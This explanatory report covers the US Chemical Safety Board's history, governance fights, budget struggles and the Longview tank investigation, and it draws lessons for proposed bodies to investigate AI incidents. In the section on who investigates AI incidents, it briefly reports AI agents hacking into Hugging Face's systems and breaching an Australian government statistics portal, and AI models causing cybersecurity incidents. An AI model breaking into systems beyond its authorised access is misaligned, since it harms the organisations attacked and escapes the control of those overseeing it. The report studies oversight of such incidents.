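# The US Chemical Safety Board's institutional troubles and what they suggest for an AI investigation body

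## The Chemical Safety Board, its resources, and proposals for an AI counterpart

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents at industrial chemical sites, such as refinery fires and toxic gas leaks. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it began work in January 1998. It cannot write rules, issue citations or fine anyone. It mainly publishes reports on its findings and makes safety recommendations to companies, regulators and standards bodies, which may decline them.

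Congress modelled the CSB on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and also has no power to regulate. Two regulators already dealt with chemical plants in 1990: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers workplace safety. Congress kept the new agency's investigations separate from both regulators' rulemaking, inspection and enforcement because it expected investigators to find hazards that neither regulator had addressed. The CSB is free to conclude that an explosion happened partly because an OSHA rule was too weak, which an OSHA inspector is badly placed to do. CSB's *Internal Governance*, the agency's November 2025 rule on its own procedures, lists both regulators among the recipients of the CSB's recommendations.

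The CSB has a wide mandate. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it investigates chemical incidents that kill or seriously injure someone or do substantial property damage. It is the only federal agency legally required to investigate a chemical incident when the victims are members of the general public, or when the incident could have killed or injured a number of them.

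A board of up to five members heads the agency. The president appoints them to five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. One member is the chair, who runs the agency day to day and needs separate Senate consent for that post. Since 2004 the EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has also served as the CSB's. This is slightly odd, since the EPA is one of the bodies the CSB advises, though an inspector general works at some distance from the host agency's management. The inspector general lists the CSB's worst problems each year. *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2026) lists two: weak information security and a board with only two of its five members.

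### From accident to recommendation

For most of the CSB's existence, no rule required companies to report accidents to it. The 1990 law required the agency to issue a reporting rule, but it had not done so. Environmental and worker-safety groups sued in *Air Alliance Houston v. CSB*, and in February 2019 a federal district judge gave the agency twelve months to issue one. The Accidental Release Reporting Rule took effect in March 2020, twenty-two years after the agency opened. It requires owners and operators to report to the CSB any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage.

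Next the agency decides whether to send people. Its money and staff limit how often it can, so it now summarizes far more serious chemical accidents than it investigates. In fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, companies reported 120 incidents and the CSB opened six new investigations. In January 2025 it began publishing short summaries of incidents that it lacked the resources to visit. The first three volumes cover 81 incidents, which together caused 14 deaths and more than $3.5 billion in property damage.

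The CSB did fully investigate an ammonia release at the food company Cuisine Solutions in Sterling, Virginia. Staff first went to the site in the summer of 2024. The agency published an interim update that November and the final report in September 2025, 419 days after the first deployment. The other three reports of that fiscal year took between 365 and 465 days. Most of the cost of such an investigation is salaries for the people who collect the evidence, determine the causes and draft the report. A separate emergency fund, which held $844,145 at the end of September 2025, covers fluctuations in investigation costs.

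The staff cannot publish the draft until the members approve it, either in a meeting or by notation vote, which is a written vote without a meeting. Any member can move the matter to a public meeting by calendaring it. The CSB's November 2025 rule cut the time limit for holding that meeting from 90 days to 60. Approval takes a simple majority of those voting, and a tie leaves the draft unapproved, so when only two members are in office, either can block a report. The vote costs almost nothing, but even a fully staffed and funded agency cannot publish a report without it.

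After the vote, the agency publishes the report and often an animated video of the accident. The videos are unusually successful for such a small agency, and 101 of them had drawn more than 70 million views by the end of FY 2025. This publicity matters more to the CSB than it would to a regulator, because the CSB can rely only on persuasion.

In the last step, which has no fixed end, a recommendations office follows up with each recipient until the agency closes the recommendation. From 1998 to September 2025, the CSB issued 1,025 recommendations and closed 902 of them, or 88%. The agency also closes recommendations when recipients refuse to act, so 88% is only an upper bound on the share that recipients followed.

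### Money and people

The CSB has always been small. OpenTheBooks' *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board*, from a private spending database, lists outlays of $4 million in 1998 and $8 million in 2000. The agency's budget rose from $12.0 million in FY 2021 to $13.4 million in FY 2022 and $14.4 million in FY 2023, then stayed at $14.4 million for the next two years, a cut after inflation. Congress funded the agency again for FY 2026, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), although the White House has repeatedly requested no funding for it, most recently in CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*.

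Staff numbers, by contrast, have fallen. CSB's *FY24 Congressional Budget Justification* gives an authorised staff of 49 for FY 2023 and mentions heavy attrition in the years before. In September 2025 the agency employed 42 people. The first figure counts authorised posts and the second counts filled ones, but the CSB says the federal hiring freeze of FY 2025 kept it from filling critical vacancies, including those for technical specialists. As of November 2025 it had no physical office.

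NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) allows a comparison with the agency on which Congress modelled the CSB.

| | CSB | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, FY 2025 | $14.4 million | $145 million |
| Employees, 30 September 2025 | 42 | 416 |
| Funding per employee | about $343,000 | about $349,000 |
| New domestic cases in a year | 6 | more than 1,300 |
| Recommendations since founding | 1,025 (from 1998) | 15,682 (from 1967) |

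The caseloads are not really comparable, because the NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, many of them involving one light aircraft, while a refinery explosion can occupy a CSB team for a year. The first three rows allow a better comparison. The NTSB has ten times the money and staff, but the two agencies have almost equal funding per employee, so the CSB's difficulty is its small size. The freeze and ordinary departures reduced the NTSB from a high of 445 employees in FY 2024 to 416, a loss it could spread over many offices. At the CSB, one departure can leave a whole function unstaffed, and the post of chief information officer has been vacant since June 2025. The NTSB's FY 2027 request includes $42 million to move its headquarters, enough to fund the entire CSB for almost three years.

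Money has not always been the CSB's main constraint. In FY 2021, its net outlays were $10.0 million on a budget of $12.0 million. Outlays lag behind commitments, so not all of the gap was unused money, but it still suggests that the agency had trouble turning its budget into staff and work. But by FY 2025, the agency was committing 99% of its funds, and it returned only $5,300.

### Who investigates AI incidents now

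No agency investigates AI incidents the way the CSB investigates chemical accidents. The companies that build the most advanced models largely control how incidents are investigated and what the public learns about them, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Outside research groups such as METR and Redwood Research get some access, but the companies set the terms and timetables.

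In two inquiries from the autumn of 2026, the investigator was also a party to what had happened. In September Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its models had caused. In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published an inquiry into an incident in a test that it had run itself. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and the people closest to an event often understand it best. But Congress wanted to avoid this situation when it separated the CSB from the EPA and OSHA.

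Self-investigation also affects when the public and governments learn about an incident. In the summer of 2026, an AI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The public first got Hugging Face's report, then five days later the report of the company behind the model, and after that a timeline that journalists pieced together. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from that July, describes this as understanding that arrived backwards. At least one outsider, the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra, took part in an investigation of the hack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In another case, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and, according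 to the Australian prime minister, told his government on 10 September by writing to a general email inbox.

European law requires AI providers to investigate their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report what the investigation found. An outside investigator would also need evidence that only the companies hold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts this evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used, and recommends that developers keep it and make it available to investigators. Logs are lost unless someone decides to keep them, whereas a burnt-out reactor vessel stays at the site until the CSB arrives.

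### Proposals for an AI investigation body

The proposal closest to the CSB in form is a bill that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in September 2026. It would set up a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board would mainly investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, but it would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight. It could subpoena witnesses, would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and would coordinate with the secretary of commerce. It would not assign fault or liability. Johnson's account of the bill gives no budget and mentions neither the CSB nor the NTSB, though the board's design resembles theirs. *Bipartisan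 bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties backed a separate bill for such a board in November, amid a run of technology outages.

Other 2026 bills would collect reports but create no body to investigate them. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The secretary of commerce would choose that official without a Senate vote or a fixed term, and the bill appropriates no money for the work. It also grants no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises this and prefers the arrangement in aviation, where one office takes confidential reports and the NTSB, which has subpoena power,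 finds out what happened. The commentary does not mention the CSB.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, has proposed a similar reporting duty. His AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Companies would have seven days to report, and the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats, according to PYMNTS. Bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) would require the secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days of enactment. The secretary and the heads of other agencies would pick its members, so the board would be much less independent of the executive branch than the CSB is.

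Congress could also do some of the investigating itself. IAPP reports that House Democrats have begun to prepare for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI firms. A committee can compel testimony, but its priorities change with the majority, and it has no reason to avoid assigning blame.

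Researchers who write about an AI investigation body mostly cite aviation as a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the NTSB and its French counterpart as investigators independent of both the airlines and their regulators. It argues that without this independence, companies tend to bury incident reports and regulators tend to use them politically. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) also cites the NTSB but proposes a stronger agency, with access to all the information it needs to find root causes and the power to make AI providers carry out its recommendations. That power would fix the CSB's most obvious weakness, which is that recipients can reject its recommendations. But it would also make the investigator a regulator, with an interest in how people judge its earlier orders, and companies might well tell it less.

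Earlier ideas were more modest. For example, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary hub for AI incident reports, probably at the federal standards institute.

The US has already tried an NTSB for digital failures, the Cyber Safety Review Board. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recounts that a 2021 executive order created the board to investigate complex cybersecurity failures and turn the lessons into recommendations. It had no subpoena power and no basis in statute. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was investigating a breach of US telecoms companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that an AI investigator needs a statute, because the NTSB has one and has lasted almost sixty years, while the cyber board lasted three.

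The CSB complicates that conclusion. Much like the board Markey proposes, it has a statute and Senate-confirmed members with fixed terms. The statute has kept it in existence, but it still depends on Congress for money every year and on presidents to nominate members, and neither has been dependable. The NTSB, the model for these proposals, has more than 400 employees and a reputation built over decades. A new AI board would probably start with a staff and budget closer to the CSB's, so a resignation or missed appropriation would hurt it about as much as it would the CSB.

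## Rafael Moure-Eraso's chairmanship, 2010 to 2015

The law that created the CSB makes the chair its "Chief Executive Officer" and gives the chair its "executive and administrative functions", but defines neither term. It also lets the members make whatever procedural and administrative rules the agency needs. It is therefore unclear how far the chair may act alone, for instance in hiring a senior official or spending the budget. The members were fighting over this within two years of the agency's opening, and the fight resumed when Rafael Moure-Eraso became chair in 2010.

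### The 2000 legal opinion and Board Order 28

The first chair, Paul Hill, believed he controlled everything except investigation reports, regulations, and recommendations to the EPA and the secretary of labor, which needed a vote. The other members thought his role was to run the agency day to day under policies they set. Hill gave up the chair in January 2000 but stayed on as a member, and the infighting continued. A colleague admitted that it had hurt the CSB's ability to finish reports, according to EHS Today's *Paul Hill Resigns from Chemical Safety Board*. Both sides asked the Justice Department for an opinion and agreed to be bound by it.

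The Justice Department's *Division of Powers and Responsibilities* (26 June 2000) mostly favoured the members. The members as a whole make policy, and the chair carries it out and handles daily administration, subject to their oversight. If they disagree with the chair about who should decide something, the members' decision prevails unless it is arbitrary or unreasonable. The department relied partly on company law, under which a chief executive is subordinate to the board of directors. It left the chair some managerial freedom that the members may not intrude on, but declined to say which matters this covered.

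Hill had also argued that the CSB's chair should be as powerful as the chair of the NTSB, on which the CSB was modeled. The department replied that the NTSB chair's power came largely from custom and delegation, and that the NTSB's statute required its chair to follow the members' general policies. Moure-Eraso made the same comparison fifteen years later.

In 2002 the members adopted Board Order 28, an internal rule that put the opinion into practice but that nobody outside the agency enforced. According to testimony in the House Oversight Committee's hearing record, *Rebuilding the Chemical Safety Board* (2015), the order required the members to vote on the budget, spending above $50,000, the heads of administrative units and appointments to the senior executive service.

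### Early disputes and the backlog

Moure-Eraso had worked as an industrial hygienist for two unions and then taught at the University of Massachusetts Lowell for 22 years. When he took over in June 2010, the CSB had 22 open investigations, the most in its history. It was also about to start its largest investigation, into the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explosion that had killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico that April. Representative Henry Waxman, a senior House Democrat, asked the CSB to investigate, and Moure-Eraso's predecessor, John Bresland, agreed on 18 June.

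That investigation had cost $4.25 million by December 2013, against an annual budget of about $11 million, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Whistleblower Reprisal and Management Failures at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board* (2014). Jeff Wanko, a former investigator, recalled that the CSB spent more than $100,000 a month on it. He said an average full investigation cost about $400,000 and took 18 months. The CSB said it had warned Congress that the job was beyond its resources and that it never received extra money.

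The disputes with the other members began in February 2011, when Moure-Eraso hired Richard Loeb as his own counsel without the vote that Board Order 28 required. That May, board member William Wright calendared the annual budget because he wanted more detail. Moure-Eraso claimed that this "impounded" the money and directed the staff to carry out the budget anyway. He also tried to dismiss the agency's general counsel, Christopher Warner, but the members blocked him. He later demoted Warner, and Loeb became general counsel in October 2012.

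The evidence that Moure-Eraso disregarded Board Order 28 is good, because his own managing director, Daniel Horowitz, told House staff that the agency followed only some of it. Horowitz added that earlier chairs had also varied in how far they consulted the members. The House staff also wrote that Moure-Eraso had never seriously tried to change the orders he disliked. This seems unfair, because an employee told them that Moure-Eraso had proposed changes in November 2011 and that Bresland, who was still a member, had calendared the proposal for a meeting that never took place. At the time, the CSB had no effective deadline for taking up calendared items, so one member could shelve a proposal indefinitely.

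The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Needs to Complete More Timely Investigations* (2013) measured delays in the CSB's investigations by comparing how many it planned to finish each year with how many it finished. The report also calculated how many investigators left the agency.

| Fiscal year | Planned | Finished | Investigator turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
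| 2007 | 10 | 10 | not given |
| 2008 | 6 | 6 | 19% |
| 2009 | 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 2010 | 8 | 4 | 5% |
| 2011 | 15 | 5 | 19% |
| 2012 | 8 | 2 | 14% |

Over the six years the CSB finished 31 of 53 planned investigations, and the auditors found six that had been open for more than three years. The auditors blamed turnover, missing performance measures, disordered files, outdated procedures and the lack of a plan for closing old cases. Some of these problems predated Moure-Eraso. The CSB was already missing its targets in FY 2009, and investigators left at about the same rate in 2008 and 2009 as in 2011. But in FY 2012 the CSB finished only two investigations, even though it had 22 investigators, more than in any of the previous four years. The agency accepted six of the auditors' nine recommendations.

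### Complaints, withheld documents and a resignation

In 2011, several CSB employees complained about improper hiring to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. In October 2012, several employees complained of retaliation. *Whistleblower Reprisal and Management Failures at the Chemical Safety Board* (Lerner, 2014), testimony by the head of that office, describes a slow investigation. The CSB did not deliver documents due in January 2013 until May, and it withheld some as confidential communications with its lawyers. Lerner's office had to subpoena a senior manager to stop the interview dates from being pushed back. One complaint was settled in April 2014, and the others were still pending that June.

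The House staff said that Moure-Eraso had retaliated, based on accounts from current and former employees. In a June 2015 interview for Government Executive's *How a Political Appointee Gets Fired in Washington*, he said that four years of investigation had never upheld the complaints. Lerner did not announce a finding of retaliation, and the settlement doesn't show whether he retaliated, since an agency can settle without having done wrong.

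The charge that the CSB obstructed its inspector general rests on firmer evidence. In the autumn of 2012 the inspector general, Arthur Elkins, began investigating a claim that someone at the Office of Special Counsel had told Loeb who the whistleblowers were. Loeb denied it, and the claim was still unproven in March 2015. The CSB refused to hand over some of the records Elkins requested. In September 2013 Elkins sent Moure-Eraso a "seven-day letter", a formal warning of a serious problem that an agency head must pass to Congress within a week. Moure-Eraso argued that if the CSB released its lawyers' messages, it would lose its legal privilege against the same employees in court. The House staff thought he was mistaken, because an inspector general is legally part of the agency. The CSB handed over the records only after a House committee directed it to in June 2014.

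Meanwhile the members were delaying each other's reports. In January 2014 Mark Griffon and Beth Rosenberg outvoted Moure-Eraso to postpone a report on a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. They wanted 120 more days to consider its main recommendation, that California adopt a "safety case" system, under which a refinery must show that it has identified its hazards and controls them. Later that month Moure-Eraso and Horowitz turned a planned vote on another report into a "listening session", and Griffon and Rosenberg learned of the change from the press. That report covered an April 2010 explosion that killed seven people at Tesoro's refinery in Washington State. An investigator had drafted a version before leaving in March 2011, but the CSB started again and published the final report in May 2014, four years after the explosion.

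Rosenberg resigned on 31 May 2014, leaving only Moure-Eraso and Griffon on the board. She told the House committee that she had served 17 months of a five-year term (Rosenberg, 2014, *Whistleblower Reprisal and Management Failures at the US Chemical Safety Board*). She had told a reporter that members could have little influence because nobody had properly defined their role in relation to the chair.

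### The House report and the first consultants

The House staff published their report on 19 June 2014, on behalf of two Republican committee chairmen. After interviewing ten current and former employees and reading several hundred documents, they concluded that Moure-Eraso and Horowitz had created a "toxic work environment" that drove out at least nine experienced employees, from a staff of about 40. Several of those who left gave this as their reason. Wanko said he decided to leave after Horowitz implied, in front of his peers, that he was a fool for bringing up the cost of investigations. Everyone interviewed except Horowitz and Loeb described the workplace as hostile.

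This is good evidence of how the agency treated those employees, but the report is less reliable on numbers and motives. It says the number of investigators fell from 11 in June 2010 to three by early 2013, but the inspector general counted 18 people involved in investigations in April 2013. The figure of three may count only those who remained of the original 11. The report also suggests that Horowitz replaced the lead investigator at a Tennessee metal-powder plant with a former union member because a union drive there had just failed, but the witness who raised this said he didn't know the motive.

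Moure-Eraso pointed out to Government Executive that no Democrats had signed the report, which is a fair reason to discount its tone. But the complaint about governance didn't depend on the Republicans' account. Waxman, a Democrat who had long supported the CSB, had already sent the agency seven recommendations for fixing its management. In July 2014 the Carden Group, a consultancy the CSB had hired, called it "mandatory" to restore governance by the board members.

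### The vote of 28 January 2015

By January 2015 the CSB had a third member, Manuel Ehrlich, a chemist from industry, and the Senate had confirmed a fourth, Rick Engler, who had not yet taken office. On the night of 28 January the members met in public in Richmond to finish the Chevron case. Ehrlich then introduced a motion that was not on the agenda, and Griffon received the 22-page text only after Ehrlich had read out a summary. Griffon tried to table the motion but failed, and it passed two to one.

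It rescinded 18 Board Orders, including number 28, and gave the chair control of senior appointments and of spending above $50,000. It also cancelled three investigations, each open for more than four years, into accidents at a Citgo refinery in Texas, the Silver Eagle refinery in Utah and the Horsehead zinc plant in Pennsylvania, where two workers had died. Griffon estimated that the CSB had spent more than $800,000 on them. The inspector general's office said some of the rescinded orders contained financial and management controls that it was auditing at the time.

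Ehrlich said that most of the orders were inaccurate, obsolete or unused, and that he wanted clear lines of authority for future chairs. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Rafael Moure-Eraso* (2015), Moure-Eraso argued that Board Order 28 had never been valid, because in 2002 the members had not let a new chair and another new member vote on it. But his own side had held its vote eight days before Engler took up his post. He also said that the new arrangement followed the NTSB, a comparison the Justice Department had rejected in 2000.

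Griffon and Engler agreed with a congressman who called the vote a power grab. But two of the three members could probably hand hiring and spending to the chair legally, because the 2000 opinion lets a majority delegate most of its powers. The stronger objection is that Griffon had no time to read the text and Engler had no chance to take part in the vote.

The cancellations also complicate Moure-Eraso's best defence, his output. He testified that the CSB had published eight reports in nine months, a record, and had cut its open investigations from 22 to six. Those reports were real work, but three of the old investigations were cancelled without a final report. The agency was also opening few new ones. In FY 2015 it investigated one of 27 fatal chemical accidents, according to Bermel's (2016) article in *Chemicals* on an inspector general's audit.

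### E-mail, the hearing and the resignation

Twelve days before the Richmond vote, the inspector general had reported to President Obama that Moure-Eraso, Loeb and Horowitz had deliberately used private e-mail for CSB business and had not preserved the messages, in violation of the Federal Records Act (Elkins, 2015, *Chemical Safety and Hazard Board*). Elkins found no basis for prosecution and referred the case to the president because nobody at the CSB ranks above the chair. The act carries no penalties, according to Government Executive's *Embattled Safety Agency Head Used Personal Email* (2015).

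Moure-Eraso told investigators that he had wanted Loeb's advice on hostile messages from other members and did not trust a lawyer in the general counsel's office. He later said that private e-mail was common at the agency when he arrived, and that two other members had also used it. His testimony about when the practice ended did him more damage. In June 2014 he had told the House committee that it ended about a year and a half earlier, but Elkins had a private message from August 2013. Moure-Eraso said he had only forwarded a press article by mistake. The text Elkins quotes also discusses how to respond to criticism and the urgency of finishing the Deepwater report.

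The House committee questioned Moure-Eraso a second time on 4 March 2015, the day after Obama nominated a successor. Its members had new findings from Vantage, another consulting firm the CSB had hired, which reported that 80% of employees were very frustrated with top leadership and 47% saw a climate that discouraged dissent. Moure-Eraso replied that two staff members had secretly altered the findings, and he asked the inspector general to investigate. The senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, alleged that management had retaliated against the employee who oversaw the contract. Neither claim had been investigated yet. Engler said the findings troubled him regardless of what had happened to the document.

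Some of the politicians' statements at the hearing were less precise. The committee's Republican chairman said that the CSB had the worst morale in the federal government, while a Democratic colleague said it ranked near the bottom among very small agencies.

Moure-Eraso said that the earlier criticism had humbled him, but that he had 15 weeks left and wanted to finish the remaining reports. In the interview that June he blamed the chemical and oil industries and "their friendly Congressmen", who he said opposed stricter safety rules. He also said that he was less skilled at answering non-technical questions because English wasn't his first language. Industry opposition can't explain all of the criticism. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democrat whose district included the Chevron refinery, broadly shared Moure-Eraso's interest in European safety regulation, but said that the CSB's dysfunction had led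 him to hold back a bill on it in California. DeSaulnier asked Moure-Eraso to resign as soon as possible.

Fourteen House members, seven of them Democrats, called for Moure-Eraso's resignation in a letter on 18 March. At about that time, he learned from a CNN query that the White House would ask him to resign. He did so on 26 March, three months before his term ended. CSB members have protected tenure, and the other members could outvote the chair but could not control him. Removing him took pressure from both parties and a request from the president's staff.

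### The June 2015 rule

At the March hearing, Engler had suggested putting the CSB's procedures into a federal regulation so that they would outlast any one chair. By June he was interim chair, and the agency issued such a rule. It requires at least four public meetings a year and a public vote on any calendared item within 60 days, originally 90.

The deadline stops anyone from shelving a proposal by calendaring it, as happened to Moure-Eraso's own changes in 2011 and to a request from Griffon and Rosenberg for a public meeting on the status of all open investigations. The deadline doesn't help when the chair never asks for a vote, as with Loeb's hiring. It also would not have stopped Moure-Eraso from spending the 2011 budget while Wright's objection waited for a meeting.

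The four meetings make it harder for a chair to keep the agency's business out of public view for long. They don't prevent surprise motions like the one in Richmond, which the board voted on at a public meeting. A majority can still amend the regulation, but it has to publish the change.

The NTSB's statute addresses how authority is divided between the chair and the members. As of 1990, it listed the chair's administrative powers to appoint and supervise staff, distribute work among them and spend the agency's funds, and it required the chair to follow the members' general policies and decisions. Congress wrote no such list for the CSB, whose members have repeatedly had to settle the matter themselves. They came into conflict with a later chair, Katherine Lemos, and there is now a 2026 version of Board Order 28.

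## Proposals to eliminate the board, 2017 to 2026

Congress created the CSB by statute, and only another statute can abolish it. A president can, however, ask Congress to give it no money, as President Trump has done in each of his six budgets since 2017. If Congress agreed, the CSB would still exist in law but would have no staff to investigate explosions. Congress refused the first five requests and has not yet decided on the sixth.

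| Fiscal year | White House request | Result in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, 2019, 2020 | Elimination | Funded each year |
| 2021 | Elimination | $12.0 million |
| 2026 | $0 | $14.0 million |
| 2027 | $0 | $14.0 million in the House committee's bill; no final decision by early December 2026 |

### The FY 2026 and FY 2027 budgets

On 30 May 2025 the White House proposed no FY 2026 funding for the CSB. It also wanted the agency to pay for its own closure from its $844,145 emergency fund, about what the CSB spends in three weeks.

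The House Appropriations Committee instead voted 33 to 28 on 22 July for a bill that cut the CSB's funding to $8.2 million, according to Safety+Health's *House committee approves bill with Chemical Safety Board funding*. That was 43% less than the year before, and enough for about 24 of the agency's 42 people at the FY 2025 level of funding per employee. Two days later the Senate committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that kept the full $14.4 million, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*.

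The fiscal year began on 1 October with a 43-day government shutdown. In January 2026 both chambers agreed on $14 million for the board, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The president signed the bill on 23 January (House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026)), almost eight months after he proposed closing the agency.

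The final votes were 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, but they are weak evidence of support for the CSB because the same act funded several large departments. The amount the CSB received is better evidence, because negotiators could have chosen the midpoint between the two committees' figures, about $11 million, but settled close to the Senate's figure.

For FY 2027 the White House again requested no funding for the CSB. The only reason given in the CSB's budget document is the administration's plan to "streamline functions across government". The House bill again began with a deep cut, to $8 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The committee changed that figure after an accident in Washington State.

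### The Longview investigation

On 26 May 2026 a 900,000-gallon tank of white liquor, a caustic solution used in papermaking, failed at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging mill in Longview, Washington. The accident killed 11 workers and injured others. It was probably the state's deadliest workplace disaster in nearly a century, according to Dake's *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding* (2026).

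A CSB team was in Longview within days. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, pointed out that the agency then had money only until 30 September, about four months away, and that its investigations generally take six to 18 months. If Congress had granted the president's request, the CSB would probably have closed before publishing its findings.

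In August the CSB disclosed that an assessment ten months earlier had found the tank "not fit for continued service", according to PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). The mill had kept using the tank, and investigators were still working out why it failed.

Longview is in the district of Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat who sits on the House Appropriations Committee. On 3 June, eight days after the accident, the committee adopted her amendment to add more than $5 million to the CSB's budget and restore it to $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026)). Members of both parties supported it. Mike Simpson, the Idaho Republican who chairs the subcommittee responsible, had defended the broader bill as making "fiscally responsible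 reductions", according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. Gluesenkamp Perez thought Idaho's ties to the timber industry had helped her case.

The CSB might well have survived without the Longview accident. The Senate had restored its funding a year earlier without comparable pressure from a local disaster. But the House committee changed its position within days of the accident, which happened in a committee member's district, and an agency can't count on such pressure every year.

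Gluesenkamp Perez urged Senate appropriators in July to fund the CSB (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (2026)). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on 12 November, but its announcement gives no amounts for individual agencies. Meanwhile, the government is running on a stopgap bill that the House passed on 1 September and that provides money through 11 December (ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026)). The stopgap bills that Congress considered over the summer continued FY 2026 funding levels for agencies such as the CSB (Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026)). So in the first week of December 2026, the CSB has only a few more days of funding at the FY 2026 rate,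 and the Longview investigation is still open.

### Does the CSB duplicate the EPA and OSHA?

The administration's main argument is that the EPA and OSHA already have the authority to do the CSB's work. In 2025 it added that the CSB produces unprompted studies and recommends policies it has no power to enforce. After Longview, the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, said again that the CSB duplicates other agencies' work. It also called the CSB "an unconstitutional independent agency" because the president cannot oversee it as he sees fit.

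The CSB's work partly overlaps with that of other agencies, whose investigators may arrive after the same explosion wanting the same records and witnesses. But OSHA and the EPA mainly look for violations of existing rules, and OSHA has only six months from a violation to issue a citation. All four reports that the CSB published in FY 2025 took at least a year. In six months, an inspector can establish that a company broke a rule, but has less time and less reason to ask whether the rule was good enough. At Longview, OSHA wasn't the obvious substitute for the CSB, because Washington State runs its own workplace inspections.

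John Bresland, the former CSB chair, made a similar point in an opinion piece that Dake quotes. He wrote that the other agencies deal with specific violations, while the CSB looks for root causes and publishes the lessons for everyone. Bresland is not neutral about his old agency, but he describes the division of labour that Congress intended in 1990.

Congress could tell OSHA or the EPA to investigate root causes too. The work would then continue, perhaps with lower overhead, but this arrangement would bring back the conflict of interest that the 1990 law was meant to avoid.

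The complaint about enforcement is accurate, but it describes a design that Congress deliberately copied from the NTSB. The objection that the CSB's studies are unprompted is odd, because accidents prompt most of them. An investigator that had to wait for a regulator's invitation would also struggle to examine that regulator's mistakes.

Closing the CSB would save little. Its $14 million budget is about 0.03% of the $42.67 billion in the House committee's FY 2027 bill for the Interior Department, the EPA and related agencies.

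CSB chair Steve Owens went further in a June 2025 video, claiming that the agency "more than pays for itself". He argued that if its lessons have prevented even one catastrophe, the savings far exceed its annual budget. The 81 accidents in the CSB's first three volumes of summaries caused an average of more than $43 million in property damage each, about three times the agency's annual budget. At that average, the CSB would cover its costs by preventing one such accident every three years, before counting any lives saved.

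But a few very large losses could account for much of that average, and Owens's argument is conditional. He did not show that the CSB had prevented an accident, which is difficult to prove and would require comparing plants that followed its recommendations with similar plants that did not. Most of the savings would also go to companies, insurers and neighbours, so the agency would still cost the government money. Society as a whole plausibly comes out ahead, but this has not been proven.

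### What the threat cost

An attempt to close an agency can do damage even if it fails, but at the CSB that damage is hard to separate from the effects of other problems. Board member Catherine Sandoval resigned in July 2025, less than two months after the FY 2026 request, and went back to teaching law at Santa Clara University. The timing isn't enough to establish that she left because of the request. A hiring freeze kept posts empty that year, but it applied across the federal government, so those vacancies can't be attributed to the elimination proposal either. In December 2025 Owens praised the CSB's fewer than 50 employees, saying that every one of them was "running as fast as they can", but his remark is little evidence of their morale.

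The proposals probably deterred some job applicants, though the effect is hard to measure. In the summer of 2025, anyone considering a job at the CSB could read that the White House wanted to close it by October and that a House committee wanted to cut its budget by 43%.

### Funding models

Congress gives the CSB its operating money one year at a time. The pending FY 2027 Interior bill would provide $14 million without extending the period for spending it. Other agencies would get better terms in the same bill. The Smithsonian Institution could spend most of its $852 million for salaries and expenses over two years. The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, would receive about $5.2 billion for services a year in advance, available from 1 October 2027.

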